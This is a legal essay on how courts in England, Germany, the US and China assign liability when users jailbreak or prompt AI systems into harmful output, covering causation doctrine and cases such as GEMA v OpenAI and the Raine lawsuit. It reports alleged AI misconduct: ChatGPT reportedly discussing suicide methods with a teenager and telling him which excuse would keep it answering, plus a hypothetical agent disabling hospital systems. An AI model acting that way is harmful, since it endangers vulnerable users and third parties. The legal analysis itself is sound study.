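The pensioner or the colleague might sue a company for carelessness even if it did not mean to help anyone commit a crime. They would have to show that the carelessness caused the harm, which usually means showing that the harm would not have happened without it, for example because a working filter would have refused the request. Even then, the company can reply that somebody else chose to commit the fraud or ask for the picture. Lawyers have long accepted that one person's deliberate act can break the chain of causation between someone else's earlier mistake and the harm.

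### The prepared syringe

The classic statement of this rule is in *Causation in the Law* (1959), by the Oxford legal philosophers H.L.A. Hart and Tony Honoré. A person who creates a situation is normally no longer responsible for the resulting harm once someone else, who is not working with them, exploits it by a free, deliberate and informed act. A bank clerk who empties the safe because robbers are threatening the clerk's child would not break the chain, because the act is not free. A nurse who injects poison, thinking it is a painkiller, would not break it either, because the act is not informed.

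The House of Lords, then England's highest court, endorsed the rule in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007). According to *Manslaughter; Causation* (2008), a note in the *Journal of Criminal Law*, Simon Kennedy prepared a syringe of heroin for a man who wanted something to help him sleep. The man injected himself and died. The judges quashed Kennedy's manslaughter conviction, holding that a supplier is never guilty of that offence when a fully informed and responsible adult freely chooses to take the drug. The Court of Appeal still started from this test in a murder appeal in April 2026, according to a press summary from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary (2026).

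The test protects a supplier only if the other person's choice was free and informed. Bernard Rebelo sold a toxic chemical as a slimming aid to a young woman with an eating disorder, who died after taking it. The Court of Appeal (2021) held that he would have escaped liability for her death only if her decision to take it was, or might have been, fully free, voluntary and informed. A child who jailbreaks a chatbot to get advice on self-harm would be more like Rebelo's customer than like an adult who jailbreaks one to commit fraud.

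*Novus Actus and Beyond* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Law Journal*, argues that the rule that a free, deliberate act breaks the chain of causation does not fit the decided cases well. A heroin addict is an odd example of someone who chooses freely. English courts have also held that a gunman who uses a hostage as a shield causes the hostage's death when a police officer shoots back, even though the officer's shot is deliberate enough for the hostage's family to sue over it. The article proposes that courts weigh several factors, including whether the later act was foreseeable.

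This criticism is fair, but it does not help the victims of jailbreaks much. The difficult cases mostly involve addiction, or people reacting to a danger that someone else has put them in. A chatbot company puts no pressure on anybody to defraud pensioners, so the fraudster is much more clearly a free agent than the man Kennedy supplied.

The rule does not protect accomplices, though. Glanville Williams, a criminal lawyer whose work the judges also cited in *Kennedy*, thought that any accomplices share responsibility with the last person to act freely. A company that intends to help the fraudster can be guilty even if only the fraudster caused the loss.

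### The unlocked front door

In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), a decorator working alone in a house went out to buy wallpaper and left the front door unlocked. While he was away for about two hours, a thief walked in and stole jewellery. The thief's act was free, deliberate and informed, but the Court of Appeal still held the decorator liable because he had a duty to take care of the house, and theft was what he should have guarded against.

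The House of Lords applied similar reasoning in 1999 to a prisoner who had killed himself in a police cell. The police knew he might try and accepted that they had a duty to take care to prevent it, but argued that he had been of sound mind and had chosen to die. Lord Hoffmann replied that it would be "self-contradictory" to recognise such a duty and then say that breaking it could not have caused the death (quoted in *Reeves v Metropolitan Police Commissioner* on Kris Yotam's wiki). One judge, Lord Hobhouse, dissented because he thought voluntary suicide should be an exception.

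In 2018 the UK Supreme Court held the police liable to a passer-by who was hurt when a suspect resisted arrest and knocked into her. The officers had a duty to guard against that very resistance.

Hoffmann's reasoning is hard to fault, but it applies only once a court has accepted that the defendant had a duty to guard against the other person's act. The decorator had a contract with the householder, and the police had the prisoner in their custody. An AI company has no such connection with a pensioner who has never used its chatbot.

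### The oil tank and the vandal

A criminal court can also hold a defendant responsible despite a stranger's deliberate act, at least for some offences. In *Empress Car Company (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* (House of Lords, 1998), a company kept diesel in a tank beside a river. A low wall surrounded the tank to catch spills, but the company had run a pipe over it to make the oil easier to draw. The tap had no lock. One night someone who was never identified opened it, and the oil ran into the river.

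The judges upheld Empress's conviction for causing the pollution. Estates Gazette's *Empress Car Co (Abertillery) Ltd v National Rivers Authority* summarises the test as whether the stranger's act was a normal fact of life or something extraordinary. A normal fact of life does not break the chain of causation, even if the company could not have foreseen it. Hoffmann, who gave the main speech, regarded ordinary vandalism as normal and a terrorist attack as extraordinary.

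The Court of Appeal then tried to apply this test to drug deaths. In *Regina v Finlay* (2003), it treated the victim's injection as only one factor for the jury to consider. Another case that year involved a man who held a belt tight around his friend's arm while the friend injected himself. *Kennedy* overruled both decisions, according to nzcriminallaw (2007), a New Zealand legal blog. The judges in *Kennedy* added that the pollution case had not laid down general rules of causation.

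Both decisions can be right because, as Hoffmann argued, what counts as a cause in law depends on the purpose of the rule being applied. Parliament made causing pollution an offence, even without fault, to make companies look after dangerous substances. Manslaughter, by contrast, is a grave crime, and anyone convicted of it is publicly held to have killed somebody.

A company that switches off a filter because it slows the service does something like running the pipe over the wall. If a legislature made it an offence to cause an AI system to produce illegal images, without requiring proof of fault, using a published jailbreak would probably count as ordinary vandalism. Neither the prosecutions in China nor the German study of image models involved such an offence. For fraud or homicide, an English court would start from *Kennedy*.

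### Who must guard against strangers

English judges are reluctant to make people answer for strangers' crimes. The UK Supreme Court (2015) considered the case of a woman who had phoned the police to report threats to kill her. The police responded too slowly, and her attacker stabbed her to death before they arrived. Most of the judges rejected the negligence claim because the police had neither created the danger nor taken on responsibility for her safety.

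*Home Office v Dorset Yacht Co* (1970) shows when a court may hold a defendant liable despite someone else's deliberate act. Seven young offenders were on an island under the supervision of three officers. The youths took one boat and damaged another, whose owners alleged that the officers had gone to bed and left the youths unsupervised. The House of Lords held that the government could be liable, since the officers had control over the youths and escape by boat was the obvious risk. Lord Reid, one of the judges, thought that the later act had to be very likely, not merely foreseeable, for the chain of causation to remain unbroken.

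The Lords reached the opposite result in *Smith v Littlewoods* (1987). The retailer Littlewoods owned an empty cinema in Scotland, and young people broke in and started a fire that damaged neighbouring buildings. Nobody had told Littlewoods about earlier break-ins, and the Lords held that it did not have to post a guard against arson. Lord Goff said there is no general duty to stop others from doing deliberate harm, but he listed exceptions. They include a special relationship with the victim, control over the wrongdoer, and negligently creating a source of danger that others may foreseeably set off, such as a horse left unattended in a busy street.

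An operator can close a user's account, but that gives it much less control than custody would. For victims of jailbreaks, the source of danger is the more promising exception. It seems to fit a service built to undress people in photographs, but it would have to be stretched to cover an ordinary chatbot that users can manipulate into writing a dishonest letter.

### American and German versions

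American courts often rely on the Restatements, summaries of the law published by a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Under section 448 of the second Restatement of Torts, a person whose carelessness merely gave someone else the opportunity to commit a deliberate wrong or crime is normally not liable for the resulting harm. This does not apply if the careless person realised, or should have realised, that the opportunity might arise and that somebody might take it.

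Section 449 covers cases like the decorator's. If conduct is negligent partly because a third person is likely to act in a particular way, that act does not end liability, even if it is a crime. Section 34 of the third Restatement limits liability to harm that resulted from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

In *Kline v. 1500 Massachusetts Avenue* (1970), an intruder assaulted and robbed Kline, a tenant, in the hallway of her Washington apartment building. The landlord had once employed a doorman but let security lapse even as crime in the building rose. The court held the landlord responsible. An operator that removes filters while misuse is growing would be in a similar position, except that Kline was the landlord's tenant, while the victim of a jailbreak may have no relationship with the operator.

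Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, describe a modern trend in which misuse by others ends a defendant's liability only if it was unforeseeable. They think many courts would hear claims against developers who took no reasonable measures against misuse, because experts have warned about it and the companies acknowledge the risk. Other courts might refuse, as some have refused to hold gun makers liable for shootings, partly because they think such liability would be bad for society.

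The legal blog barnoldlaw (2024) adds that many of the feared harms have never happened, which could make them look less foreseeable. This is a serious difficulty for claims about AI-designed weapons, but much less of one for claims about fraudulent messages or fake nude pictures, which are already common.

Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, suggests that a model's creator could also defend itself in a jailbreak case by arguing that the wrongdoers repurposed the system through elaborate prompting or retraining and bypassed its safeguards. AI companies have used versions of this argument in pending lawsuits.

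In Germany the nearest equivalent of Hart and Honoré's rule is the *Regressverbot*, a ban on tracing causes back past a responsible actor. The criminal lawyer Reinhard Frank proposed it in the early twentieth century. Frank argued that once somebody freely and consciously brings about a result, earlier conditions do not count as causes of it.

German courts have not accepted Frank's theory as a general rule. They treat anything without which the result would not have happened as a cause, even if someone later acts deliberately. In 2009 a seventeen-year-old killed fifteen people in and around Winnenden, near Stuttgart, with a pistol that his father had left unlocked in a wardrobe. The Federal Court of Justice set aside the father's conviction for negligent homicide in 2012 because of a procedural error, but it did not see the son's deliberate killings as an obstacle to a conviction. The father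 was convicted again at a second trial, although under Frank's theory he would not have been liable for the deaths.

Roxin also rejected the ban, but did not want careless people to answer for every crime that followed. Roxin argued that people may generally trust others not to commit deliberate crimes until they can recognise that someone is inclined to commit one. This rule works well for an operator that has read a user's requests and can see what the user is after. It is less clear how it applies to a developer who knows that thousands of users are inclined to commit crimes but cannot identify any of them. The ban still has defenders, who think ordinary, harmless conduct should not become criminal just because somebody else uses it to commit a crime.

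None of this affects a German prosecution over the pensioner, since careless fraud is not a crime there. It could matter a great deal if a jailbroken model's instructions helped someone to kill. In compensation cases, German judges ask whether the duty the defendant broke was meant to protect against the later act. This usually leads to the same result as in the decorator's case.

### The pensioner and the colleague

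Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the pensioner's claim against the company fails because the user freely made the telephone call, knowing it was a lie, and that act breaks the chain of causation. It makes no difference whether getting the script took one reworded request, thirty hours, a pasted prompt or an altered model. The claim would fail even if the chatbot had written the script without a jailbreak.

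Under the rule from *Stansbie*, the amount of effort is not decisive either. If the company had a duty to the pensioner to keep its chatbot from writing such scripts, it cannot defend itself by blaming the fraudster, just as the decorator could not defend himself by blaming the thief. The thirty hours the fraudster spent may show that the company took good care and so did not breach its duty, but they are not a reason to find that a breach did not cause the loss.

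In England and the United States, then, the argument about the chain of causation is largely an argument about duty. The pensioner has a further problem, having lost money but suffered no injury or damage to property. English courts usually allow negligence claims for purely financial loss only if the defendant took on some responsibility towards the claimant. Many American states have similar limits, and the main negligence provision of the German Civil Code does not cover purely financial loss. The claim may well fail on this ground before a judge considers whether the fraudster's call broke the chain.

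The colleague is in a stronger legal position, at least in Germany, where the law protects a person's control over their own image and courts can award compensation for serious violations. English negligence law usually compensates psychiatric illness but not distress, so in England she would need to rely on other claims, such as misuse of private information.

The idea of an intervening act also fits less well here, because the company's machines make the image after the user asks for it. Courts would have to treat the company's part as finished when it released the service, even though it was still checking and answering each request. That seems wrong for a hosted service but right for a developer whose model the user downloaded and retrained, since by then the developer was no longer involved.

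### The knife maker

The most direct guidance on AI in English law is *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues and published in July 2026 by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of judges, lawyers and academics. It covers harm that was not deliberate, including a company's liability for harm it did not intend. The statement does not bind any court, but English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts, according to Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified*.

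Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026) explains that the taskforce compares AI companies to knife manufacturers. A manufacturer presumably knows that criminals may misuse its knives, but is not generally liable when one does, because the criminal's independent decision is likely to break the chain of causation. AI developers and operators are likewise unlikely to be liable for misuse by a bad actor, unless the AI was obviously dangerous and lacked suitable safeguards, or the company could and should have prevented the misuse but did not. The more general the purpose of the system, the more extreme the circumstances would have to be for liability to arise.

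Legal IT Insider's blunter claim, that misuse by independent bad actors breaks the chain and leaves the developer free of liability, goes too far because the exceptions could cover many cases. Unlike a knife maker, who cannot see or stop what a customer does with a knife, the operator of a hosted model receives every request and can refuse it, so it will often have had the power to prevent the misuse. The main question is then whether it "should" have done so, which the statement leaves to the facts of each case.

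In *AI liability*, the law firm A&O Shearman also doubts the comparison, but because misuse of an AI model could do far more widespread damage than misuse of a knife. It also points to *Begum v Maran* (2021), where the Court of Appeal let a claim proceed against a company that had sold a ship for scrap, knowing that it would probably end up in Bangladesh's dangerous shipbreaking yards. The court held that it was at least arguable that the seller had created a source of danger. The taskforce thinks it "not impossible" that releasing a model without suitable safeguards could also create a source of danger, but expects such cases to be rare. A&O Shearman agrees, partly because English courts are reluctant to impose duties owed to an unlimited number of people.

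### Does a safeguard prove that the company saw it coming?

A company's precautions can count against it here, as they can in a German criminal trial, because a filter built to catch jailbreaks shows that the company expected them. Under section 449, or Hoffmann's reasoning in the prison case, a company that owed the victim a duty could hardly call a jailbreak an unexpected intervention when its filter was there to stop jailbreaks.

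This seems to penalize care, and so does part of the UK statement. According to A&O Shearman, the taskforce thinks an application developer that issues updates to address risks may be more likely to have taken on a duty of care. The firm finds this surprising but not very harmful, because withholding updates makes it more likely that someone will suffer a loss and sue. If the company had a duty anyway, the missing update may prove that it breached that duty.

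A filter proves that the company foresaw jailbreaks, but this hurts the company less than it seems to. Foreseeing a jailbreak does not make the company liable; it only prevents the company from arguing that the jailbreak was unforeseeable. The victim must still prove that the company was careless, and the filter is the company's best evidence that it took care.

Rane (2026) argues in *The Foreseeability Paradox* that ordinary users cannot be expected to predict the harm, because AI systems fail in ways that people do not expect of each other. The companies that make the systems could learn much more by testing them, but have little incentive to do so. Rane would make responsibility depend on how responsibly each party acted given what it knew about the system. Courts would start from presumptions against the company, such as that AI behaves less predictably than people do. The company could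 rebut them by publishing full analyses of the model's behaviour and having independent testers examine it across its actual uses.

Rane's worked examples are a self-driving car and a hiring tool, where the person using the system is usually innocent. A user who jailbreaks a model acts deliberately, but the argument about incentives still applies, since a company that never tests for jailbreaks should not be able to say that it did not foresee them. Negligence law already partly rules out this excuse by asking what a reasonable company would have foreseen. Ignorance therefore helps a company much less in a compensation claim than it would help a manager accused in Germany of assisting a user's crime, because assisting a crime there requires intent.

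### A method that nobody expected

Even if the user's thirty hours produce a completely new kind of jailbreak, that does not necessarily mean that nobody could have foreseen it or that the chain of causation must break.

Courts usually require only that the general kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workers left an open manhole in an Edinburgh street with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that nobody would have predicted, and he was badly burned. The House of Lords held the employer liable because it was foreseeable that a lamp could burn a child. Similarly, a company can know that somebody will find a jailbreak without having imagined the particular one. The UK AI Security Institute found a jailbreak in every system it tested.

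A new jailbreak method matters more to the earlier question of whether the company's carelessness made any difference. If the user would have got past every filter that a careful company could have installed, leaving one out did not cause the harm. This may be hard to prove. Mandagere (2026), in *You could be liable for not using AI*, reports the taskforce's view that courts may use experiments to fill gaps in the evidence, and may read a claimant's evidence generously if the gap exists because the defendant failed to keep records that it should have kept. A company that deleted its logs could therefore struggle to argue that the method would have beaten any such filter, if nobody can now reconstruct it.

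An unforeseeable method could still break the chain in a few situations. Courts judge foresight as of the time of the alleged carelessness, so a developer who released a model before anybody understood a whole class of attacks can fairly say that they were unforeseeable. For a hosted model, this argument fails soon after the method becomes public, because the operator is still running the service. The chain could also break if the attack were of a wholly different type, such as armed robbers forcing an engineer to switch off the filters. That is closer to Hoffmann's terrorist than to his vandal.

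Under section 34 of the third Restatement, an operator is also not liable for harm that falls outside the risks that made its conduct careless. Suppose an operator carelessly leaves a weakness that lets users make sexual pictures of real people, and somebody uses it to fake a photograph of a dented car for an insurance claim. The weakness and the jailbreak were both foreseeable, but the insurer's loss is not among the risks that made it careless to leave the weakness there, so the operator would not be liable to the insurer.

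### When the agent does something the user never wanted

The UK statement treats harm from an AI system's own autonomous acts very differently from misuse. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* quotes the taskforce as finding it "highly likely" that a developer or operator would be liable for such harm, unless acts of that kind were unforeseeable. Mandagere reports that this view draws on a comparison with children. Courts do not usually treat a child's act as breaking the chain of causation, even when it is deliberate, and an autonomous system may be similar.

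When a user tells a jailbroken agent to defraud a pensioner and it does, the user has committed a deliberate fraud. The company then has the same defence as the maker of a knife used in a stabbing, that the user's deliberate act broke the chain of causation. If the agent then disables a hospital's computers while looking for account details, nobody has made a free, deliberate and informed choice to harm the hospital. The company can still argue that the user caused this harm by removing the agent's restrictions, but that argument is weaker because the user was only careless about the hospital, and a careless act breaks the chain much less readily than a deliberate one.

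Although both losses followed from the same jailbreak, the hospital could therefore have a stronger claim against the company than the pensioner has, because nobody meant to harm the hospital.

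## Have courts treated output from a simple prompt differently from output that took contrivance?

Copyright and defamation claims usually avoid the argument about intervening acts because the output itself is the wrong, as with the colleague's picture. A chatbot that reproduces a protected song has already made a copy, so judges must decide who is responsible for making it. AI companies have argued that it is whoever worked to extract the song. Judges in Munich have twice accepted that this argument could succeed, but both times they thought the prompts were too simple.

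### Nine song lyrics

GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and lyricists in Germany, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Its lawyers had asked ChatGPT plain questions, such as what a song's lyrics were and how the chorus went. ChatGPT produced recognisable versions without searching the web, though some included invented verses.

OpenAI argued that its users were responsible because the lyrics could not have appeared without their input (Euronews, 2025). Munich's Regional Court I rejected this in November 2025 (LG München I, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell*, 2025). Under a rule of the Federal Court of Justice, the criminal-law distinction between perpetrators and accomplices decides who is liable for an unlawful copy. The Munich judges therefore asked who had control over the act. They found that OpenAI did,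 because it had chosen the training data, trained the models and was responsible for their memorising the songs. Förster (2026), a German law professor, summarises the users' role as merely setting off the copying.

The judges added that OpenAI had not lost control to the user, as might happen if a user provoked the output. The remark about provocation is important for jailbreaks, but no such case was before the court, and the judges did not explain what provoking an output would involve. The editors' summary above the judgment makes the point sound more settled than it is by saying that control *can* pass to the user.

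For some tests, GEMA's lawyers set up a custom version of the chatbot and told it that it was an expert who knew all lyrics and could reproduce them correctly and in full. The judges still called the prompts simple, so a little coaching apparently does not count as provocation.

Although the court took the idea of control from criminal law, it did not need to find intent. GEMA could get an order to stop the copying without proving fault, and negligence by OpenAI was enough for damages. The finding of control does not by itself make anyone at OpenAI criminally liable. The judges also wrote as if either the company or the user must hold control. In Roxin's theory, several people can be perpetrators of the same offence, so a user who provokes an output would not necessarily relieve the company of responsibility.

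The court ordered OpenAI to stop, to disclose what it had earned from the lyrics, and to compensate GEMA. OpenAI appealed. HLC's *GEMA v. OpenAI*, an undated case-tracker page, lists the case as pending at Munich's Higher Regional Court.

### The same prompt, 176 times

In July 2026 the court decided GEMA's case against Suno, an American company whose service turns text into finished songs. This time GEMA's staff were far more persistent. According to LG München I (2026), they pasted in the original lyrics of hits such as "Daddy Cool" and "Forever Young" and added the title and a musical style, and Suno supplied the music. They entered one prompt 176 times, another 124 times and a third only 4 times. GEMA said it then picked the recordings that showed the copying most strikingly.

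The judges again held that the company had control over the act. They reasoned that repeating an unchanged prompt does not steer the result, because the model and the odds of each possible output stay the same. They contrasted this with a user who keeps altering the input to push the output in a particular direction. GEMA had specified nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, so the model had determined those.

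On this reasoning, a user who spends thirty hours resending one request has a weaker claim to be the maker of the output than a user who spends ten minutes reworking it. That seems right about control, although the persistent user does choose which result to keep.

The judges also looked at what ordinary customers did. Online tutorials showed people how to make cover versions with Suno, and in February 2025 a Reddit user was surprised to get an error message after entering original lyrics. GEMA's prompts were therefore close to normal use. The judgment was open to appeal when the court delivered it.

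Neither case involved a jailbreak, and the Munich test is hard to apply to one. People who jailbreak a model often rework their prompts repeatedly, but they may be trying to shape the content or only to get the model to answer. If a user gets round a chatbot's refusal to recite a song and it then recites the song word for word, the user has provoked the output in the everyday sense, but the words came from the model. The judges' emphasis on steering the content suggests that the company would still be the maker, while their word "provoked" suggests that it might not be.

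The colleague's picture is an easier case. The user supplies her face and asks for the sexual content, so the user determines what makes the image illegal, even with a one-line request.

### Did the New York Times hack ChatGPT?

In December 2023 the New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in New York. The newspaper had given OpenAI's GPT-4 the beginning of an article, sometimes one sentence and sometimes several paragraphs, and the model had continued with hundreds of words that closely matched the original.

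OpenAI called this misuse. In a February 2024 court filing, it accused the Times of paying someone to hack its products and said the examples had taken tens of thousands of attempts to get. The Times's lawyers answered that they had simply used the product to look for evidence of copying.

The economist Tyler Cowen mocked the lawsuit by joking that a toothpick also contains every Times article, if a reader measures it in exactly the right way and translates the measurements into English. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) quotes this as an example of a mistaken picture of AI models, in which a model is a neutral machine and the person who prompts it does any copying.

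Their own view is that a model memorises during training. If someone can reconstruct a near-exact copy of a substantial part of an article from the model, the article is in the model whether or not anybody asks for it. A hostile user only reveals a copy that already exists, and the same model could produce it for someone with no bad intentions. The developer can retrain the model to memorise less, refuse certain prompts or check outputs against a database of protected works.

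A company whose model contains other people's articles therefore cannot treat attempts to extract them as freak events, and should design its safeguards on the assumption that somebody will try.

The toothpick comparison fails because the measuring instructions contain all the information, so anyone who could write them would already have the article. The Times's prompts contained the opening of each article, and the model supplied the rest. This suggests a rough test for contrivance, which is how much of the offending content was already in the prompt. By this test, 176 identical requests supply no more of that content than one does, and a long jailbreak that never mentions the forbidden content supplies very little.

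OpenAI still has some good replies. The fact that an article is in the model does not settle who makes a particular copy of it, just as a library owns its books but does not make the copies that readers make on its photocopier. Cooper and Grimmelmann take no position on how courts should decide the pending cases. Their argument is also about memorised text, and much harmful output is new. No picture of the colleague was ever in the model, and a bank script may be new too. In those cases, the company supplied an ability and the user decided how to use it.

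OpenAI also argued that the Times cannot infringe its own copyright, so examples that only a determined newspaper could produce would show little about what ordinary users get. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein nevertheless let the Times pursue its claim that OpenAI had contributed to infringement by users, finding the claim plausible enough at that early stage. He did not decide whether the prompting was contrived.

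The publishers then asked for 20 million anonymised ChatGPT conversations, partly to rebut the accusation of hacking. A magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to hand them over, and Stein upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI's argument about contrivance would be much weaker if ordinary users in that sample were getting long passages of news articles. It would be much stronger if hardly any were, though the copies would still be in the model.

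### Pressing the record button

American copyright law has its own test of control, called volitional conduct. A person who makes an unlawful copy is liable even without fault. That rule would be harsh on owners of machines that other people use for copying, so courts require the defendant to have done something that itself causes the copy, beyond owning or running the machine.

The leading case, from 2008, concerned Cablevision, a cable television company that wanted to let customers record programmes on its servers instead of on a box at home. A federal appeals court in New York held that the customer who presses the record button makes the copy. The judges compared Cablevision to a shop that lets customers use its photocopiers. They distinguished asking a human employee to make a copy from giving a command to a machine that obeys automatically. Cablevision chose which channels to carry,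 but the judges thought this was too remote from the copying of any particular programme.

Cablevision's customers counted as the copiers even though they only pressed a button, but in Munich a user who asked ChatGPT a plain question did not. The main difference is where the content comes from. A recorder stores whatever the broadcaster is showing. The Munich judges relied on this difference when OpenAI compared itself to online services that record internet radio, whose users count as the copiers under German law. They said a model is not a recording device, because OpenAI had largely shaped what was in it.

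American judges might well agree. In 2014 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against Aereo, a company that streamed broadcast television to subscribers through thousands of tiny antennas. In dissent, Justice Antonin Scalia focused on who chooses the content. A copy shop leaves that to the customer, while a video-on-demand service picks the films it offers. An AI developer falls somewhere in between, since it selects the training data but does not know which article a user will ask for. Cooper and Grimmelmann add that, unlike a video recorder, a model is better at producing some outputs than others, partly because of choices made in training.

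A contrived prompt should strengthen the company's case under this test, because the more closely the user directs the result, the more the model resembles the photocopier. But a company can make the same argument when the prompt was simple. Since the Supreme Court's 2026 decision for Cox, a provider is not liable for contributing to copyright infringement merely because it knows its customers infringe. Copyright owners therefore have more reason to argue that the AI company made the copy itself, and the company will reply that the user did.

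The test comes from copyright law, and a prosecutor would not have to satisfy it. Cablevision had also invited its customers to do what they did. A user who jailbreaks an image service to get the colleague's picture gives it a command that its owner tried to make it refuse, so the case for treating that user as the maker is at least as strong as it was for Cablevision's customers.

### Watermarks that nobody wanted

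In England, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the company behind the image model Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its copyright claim about outputs during the trial, after Stability had blocked the relevant prompts, so the High Court never ruled on who makes an infringing picture. The court did rule on trade marks, because some generated pictures carried distorted versions of the watermarks that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs.

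Stability argued that Getty's examples were contrived. Some of the prompts repeated captions from Getty's website, which ordinary users were unlikely to type. Stability also argued that users were responsible for the output because they wrote the prompts.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith gave judgment in November 2025. She looked at what real users in the United Kingdom had received, and was satisfied that early versions of the model had given some of them images with watermarks. The claim over later versions failed because there was no such evidence for them. She found infringement in only a few examples and described it as historic and extremely limited. But she did not accept that users were to blame for the watermarks, because Stability controlled the training pictures and could have filtered out the ones with watermarks.

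The contrived prompts thus weakened Getty's evidence about how often the problem arose, but they did not make the user responsible for it. This seems the right way to treat such prompts when the user never wanted the offending feature, and hardly anyone asks for a picture with a garbled watermark across it. People who jailbreak an image service, however, want the illegal content itself.

The judge later gave Getty permission to appeal, but on a different copyright point, whether the model itself can be an infringing copy.

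### A leading question to a search engine

In defamation cases, judges have to decide whose statement an output is. In May 2026 another chamber of Munich's Regional Court I considered the AI summaries that Google shows above its search results. Somebody had searched for a publishing house's name together with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. According to LG München I (2026), the summary began with "yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. It also linked the publisher to other businesses that the court found had no connection to it. None of the web pages that Google cited made that link.

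The judges held that the summary was Google's own statement, since Google alone could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google had argued that users could follow the links and check, but the judges replied that a false statement does not become harmless just because readers could discover the error. They also noted that the publisher had complained to Google in February and that Google had failed to check the summary against its sources.

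The search was a leading question, and a company might argue that it invited the answer. The judges dealt with this briefly, saying the case was about the answer, not the query. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, considers the falsehood fairly ordinary but the court's theory of liability unusual. The ruling is an interim injunction, and Google said in June that it would appeal, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026).

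An American judge reached the opposite result in May 2025, in a case where the user had pressed harder. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit from a web link. It first replied that it could not open the link, but when he tried again it invented an accusation of embezzlement against a radio host, Mark Walters. The Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen warnings and had not believed the accusation, and partly because Walters lacked evidence that OpenAI had been careless. The judge did not hold that the journalist had made the statement himself. The journalist's persistence hurt Walters's claim mainly because someone who has pushed past several warnings is unlikely to take the answer as fact.

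### Ultraman and Medusa

Chinese courts have put responsibility on both operators and users, in cases that differ in how much the user contributed. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court ruled on a website that generated pictures of Ultraman, the Japanese superhero, when users asked for them. The operator relied on another company's model, but the court held that the operator itself had copied and adapted the character, and ordered it to pay 10,000 yuan (about 1,400 dollars).

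The court also ordered the operator to filter keywords until ordinary prompts about Ultraman no longer produced pictures substantially similar to the original. The operator apparently complies once it stops ordinary requests, even if a determined user could still get such pictures with a contrived prompt.

In the Hangzhou case, where the court held the platform liable only as a careless contributor, users had gone further and uploaded pictures of Ultraman to train the add-on models. An appeal court upheld that ruling in December 2024. In the Shanghai case, where the court blamed the user and cleared the platform, the user had also trained an add-on model, using pictures of Medusa from the Chinese fantasy series *Battle Through the Heavens*.

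The courts treated the company as the maker when users simply asked for the character, and as at most a careless helper when users had trained the model to draw it. Three cases from three courts are too few to establish a rule, and none of the judges said the user's effort decided the case. Still, training an add-on model brings in new content, which is a much clearer contribution than trying many prompts. It is also the closest of these examples to downloading a model and retraining it until it no longer refuses.

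In March 2026, a Beijing court ruled against a user because of what the user had done with AI output. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) reports that the user published AI-generated videos about a livestreaming host who had died. The videos falsely claimed that the host had relied on pills and alcohol to work and had been under pressure to stream for fifteen hours a day. The host's agency sued for damage to its reputation. The court ordered the user to apologise and pay compensation because people must check AI-generated content before they publish it, and this user had neither labelled the videos as AI-generated nor cited any sources.

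China Daily mentions no claim against the company whose AI made the videos. The number of prompts used to make them presumably would not have changed the result, since the user was liable for publishing the videos without checking them.

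## What have AI companies argued in court about users who got round their safeguards?

In the copyright cases, the claimants mostly wrote the prompts themselves to collect evidence. A growing number of other American lawsuits involve people who used a chatbot and then died, killed other people or made sexual pictures of them. In a few of these, the company says that the user got round its safeguards. In most of the others, the chatbot seems to have answered without the user having to do so. Sometimes the two sides describe the same conversations so differently that it is hard to tell whether the user got round the safeguards.

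By early December 2026, no American court seems to have decided whether an AI company escapes liability when a user gets round its safeguards. The arguments so far come from complaints, motions and early rulings on other points.

### Adam Raine

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, killed himself in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco that August. In their *First Amended Complaint*, they say that ChatGPT discussed methods of suicide with their son, discouraged him from letting his family notice, and offered to draft a suicide note. They are suing for wrongful death, defective design and failure to warn.

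OpenAI denied liability in its formal answer that November. In a passage quoted by Futurism, the company argued that if anything caused the death, it was Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product. Gizmodo reports that OpenAI accused him of breaking its rules by using ChatGPT without parental permission, using it for self-harm and bypassing its safety measures. OpenAI also said that the model had pointed him to sources of help more than 100 times and that he had repeatedly disguised his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

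American defendants normally list every defence they might want later, because they risk losing any they leave out. We can therefore tell little from the five kinds of misuse about what OpenAI would argue at trial. The accusation that Adam disguised his intentions is more specific, and is the closest thing to a jailbreak in any of the suits over deaths.

Adam's parents say that ChatGPT was working as OpenAI had designed it. They say it originally refused outright to discuss self-harm, but in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to keep the conversation going and help users feel heard. In February 2025 OpenAI took suicide and self-harm off its list of prohibited content. Adam went from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April. The family has also said that the chatbot told him what sort of explanation would allow it to keep answering.

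If that last allegation is right, "bypassing" hardly describes what he did, because ChatGPT itself told him which excuse would work. A false explanation is also less likely to succeed after months of conversation, and the parents say that OpenAI's systems tracked their son's decline throughout.

OpenAI's best evidence is the hundred or more referrals to help, which suggest that some safeguard was working. But if the model recommends a helpline and then continues the conversation, it has only given a warning, which the user does not have to bypass to get the next answer.

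The terms of use may help OpenAI less than it suggests in its answer. California law generally lets a minor, or the heirs of a minor who has died, cancel a contract. OpenAI could still use the terms as evidence of how it meant people to use ChatGPT.

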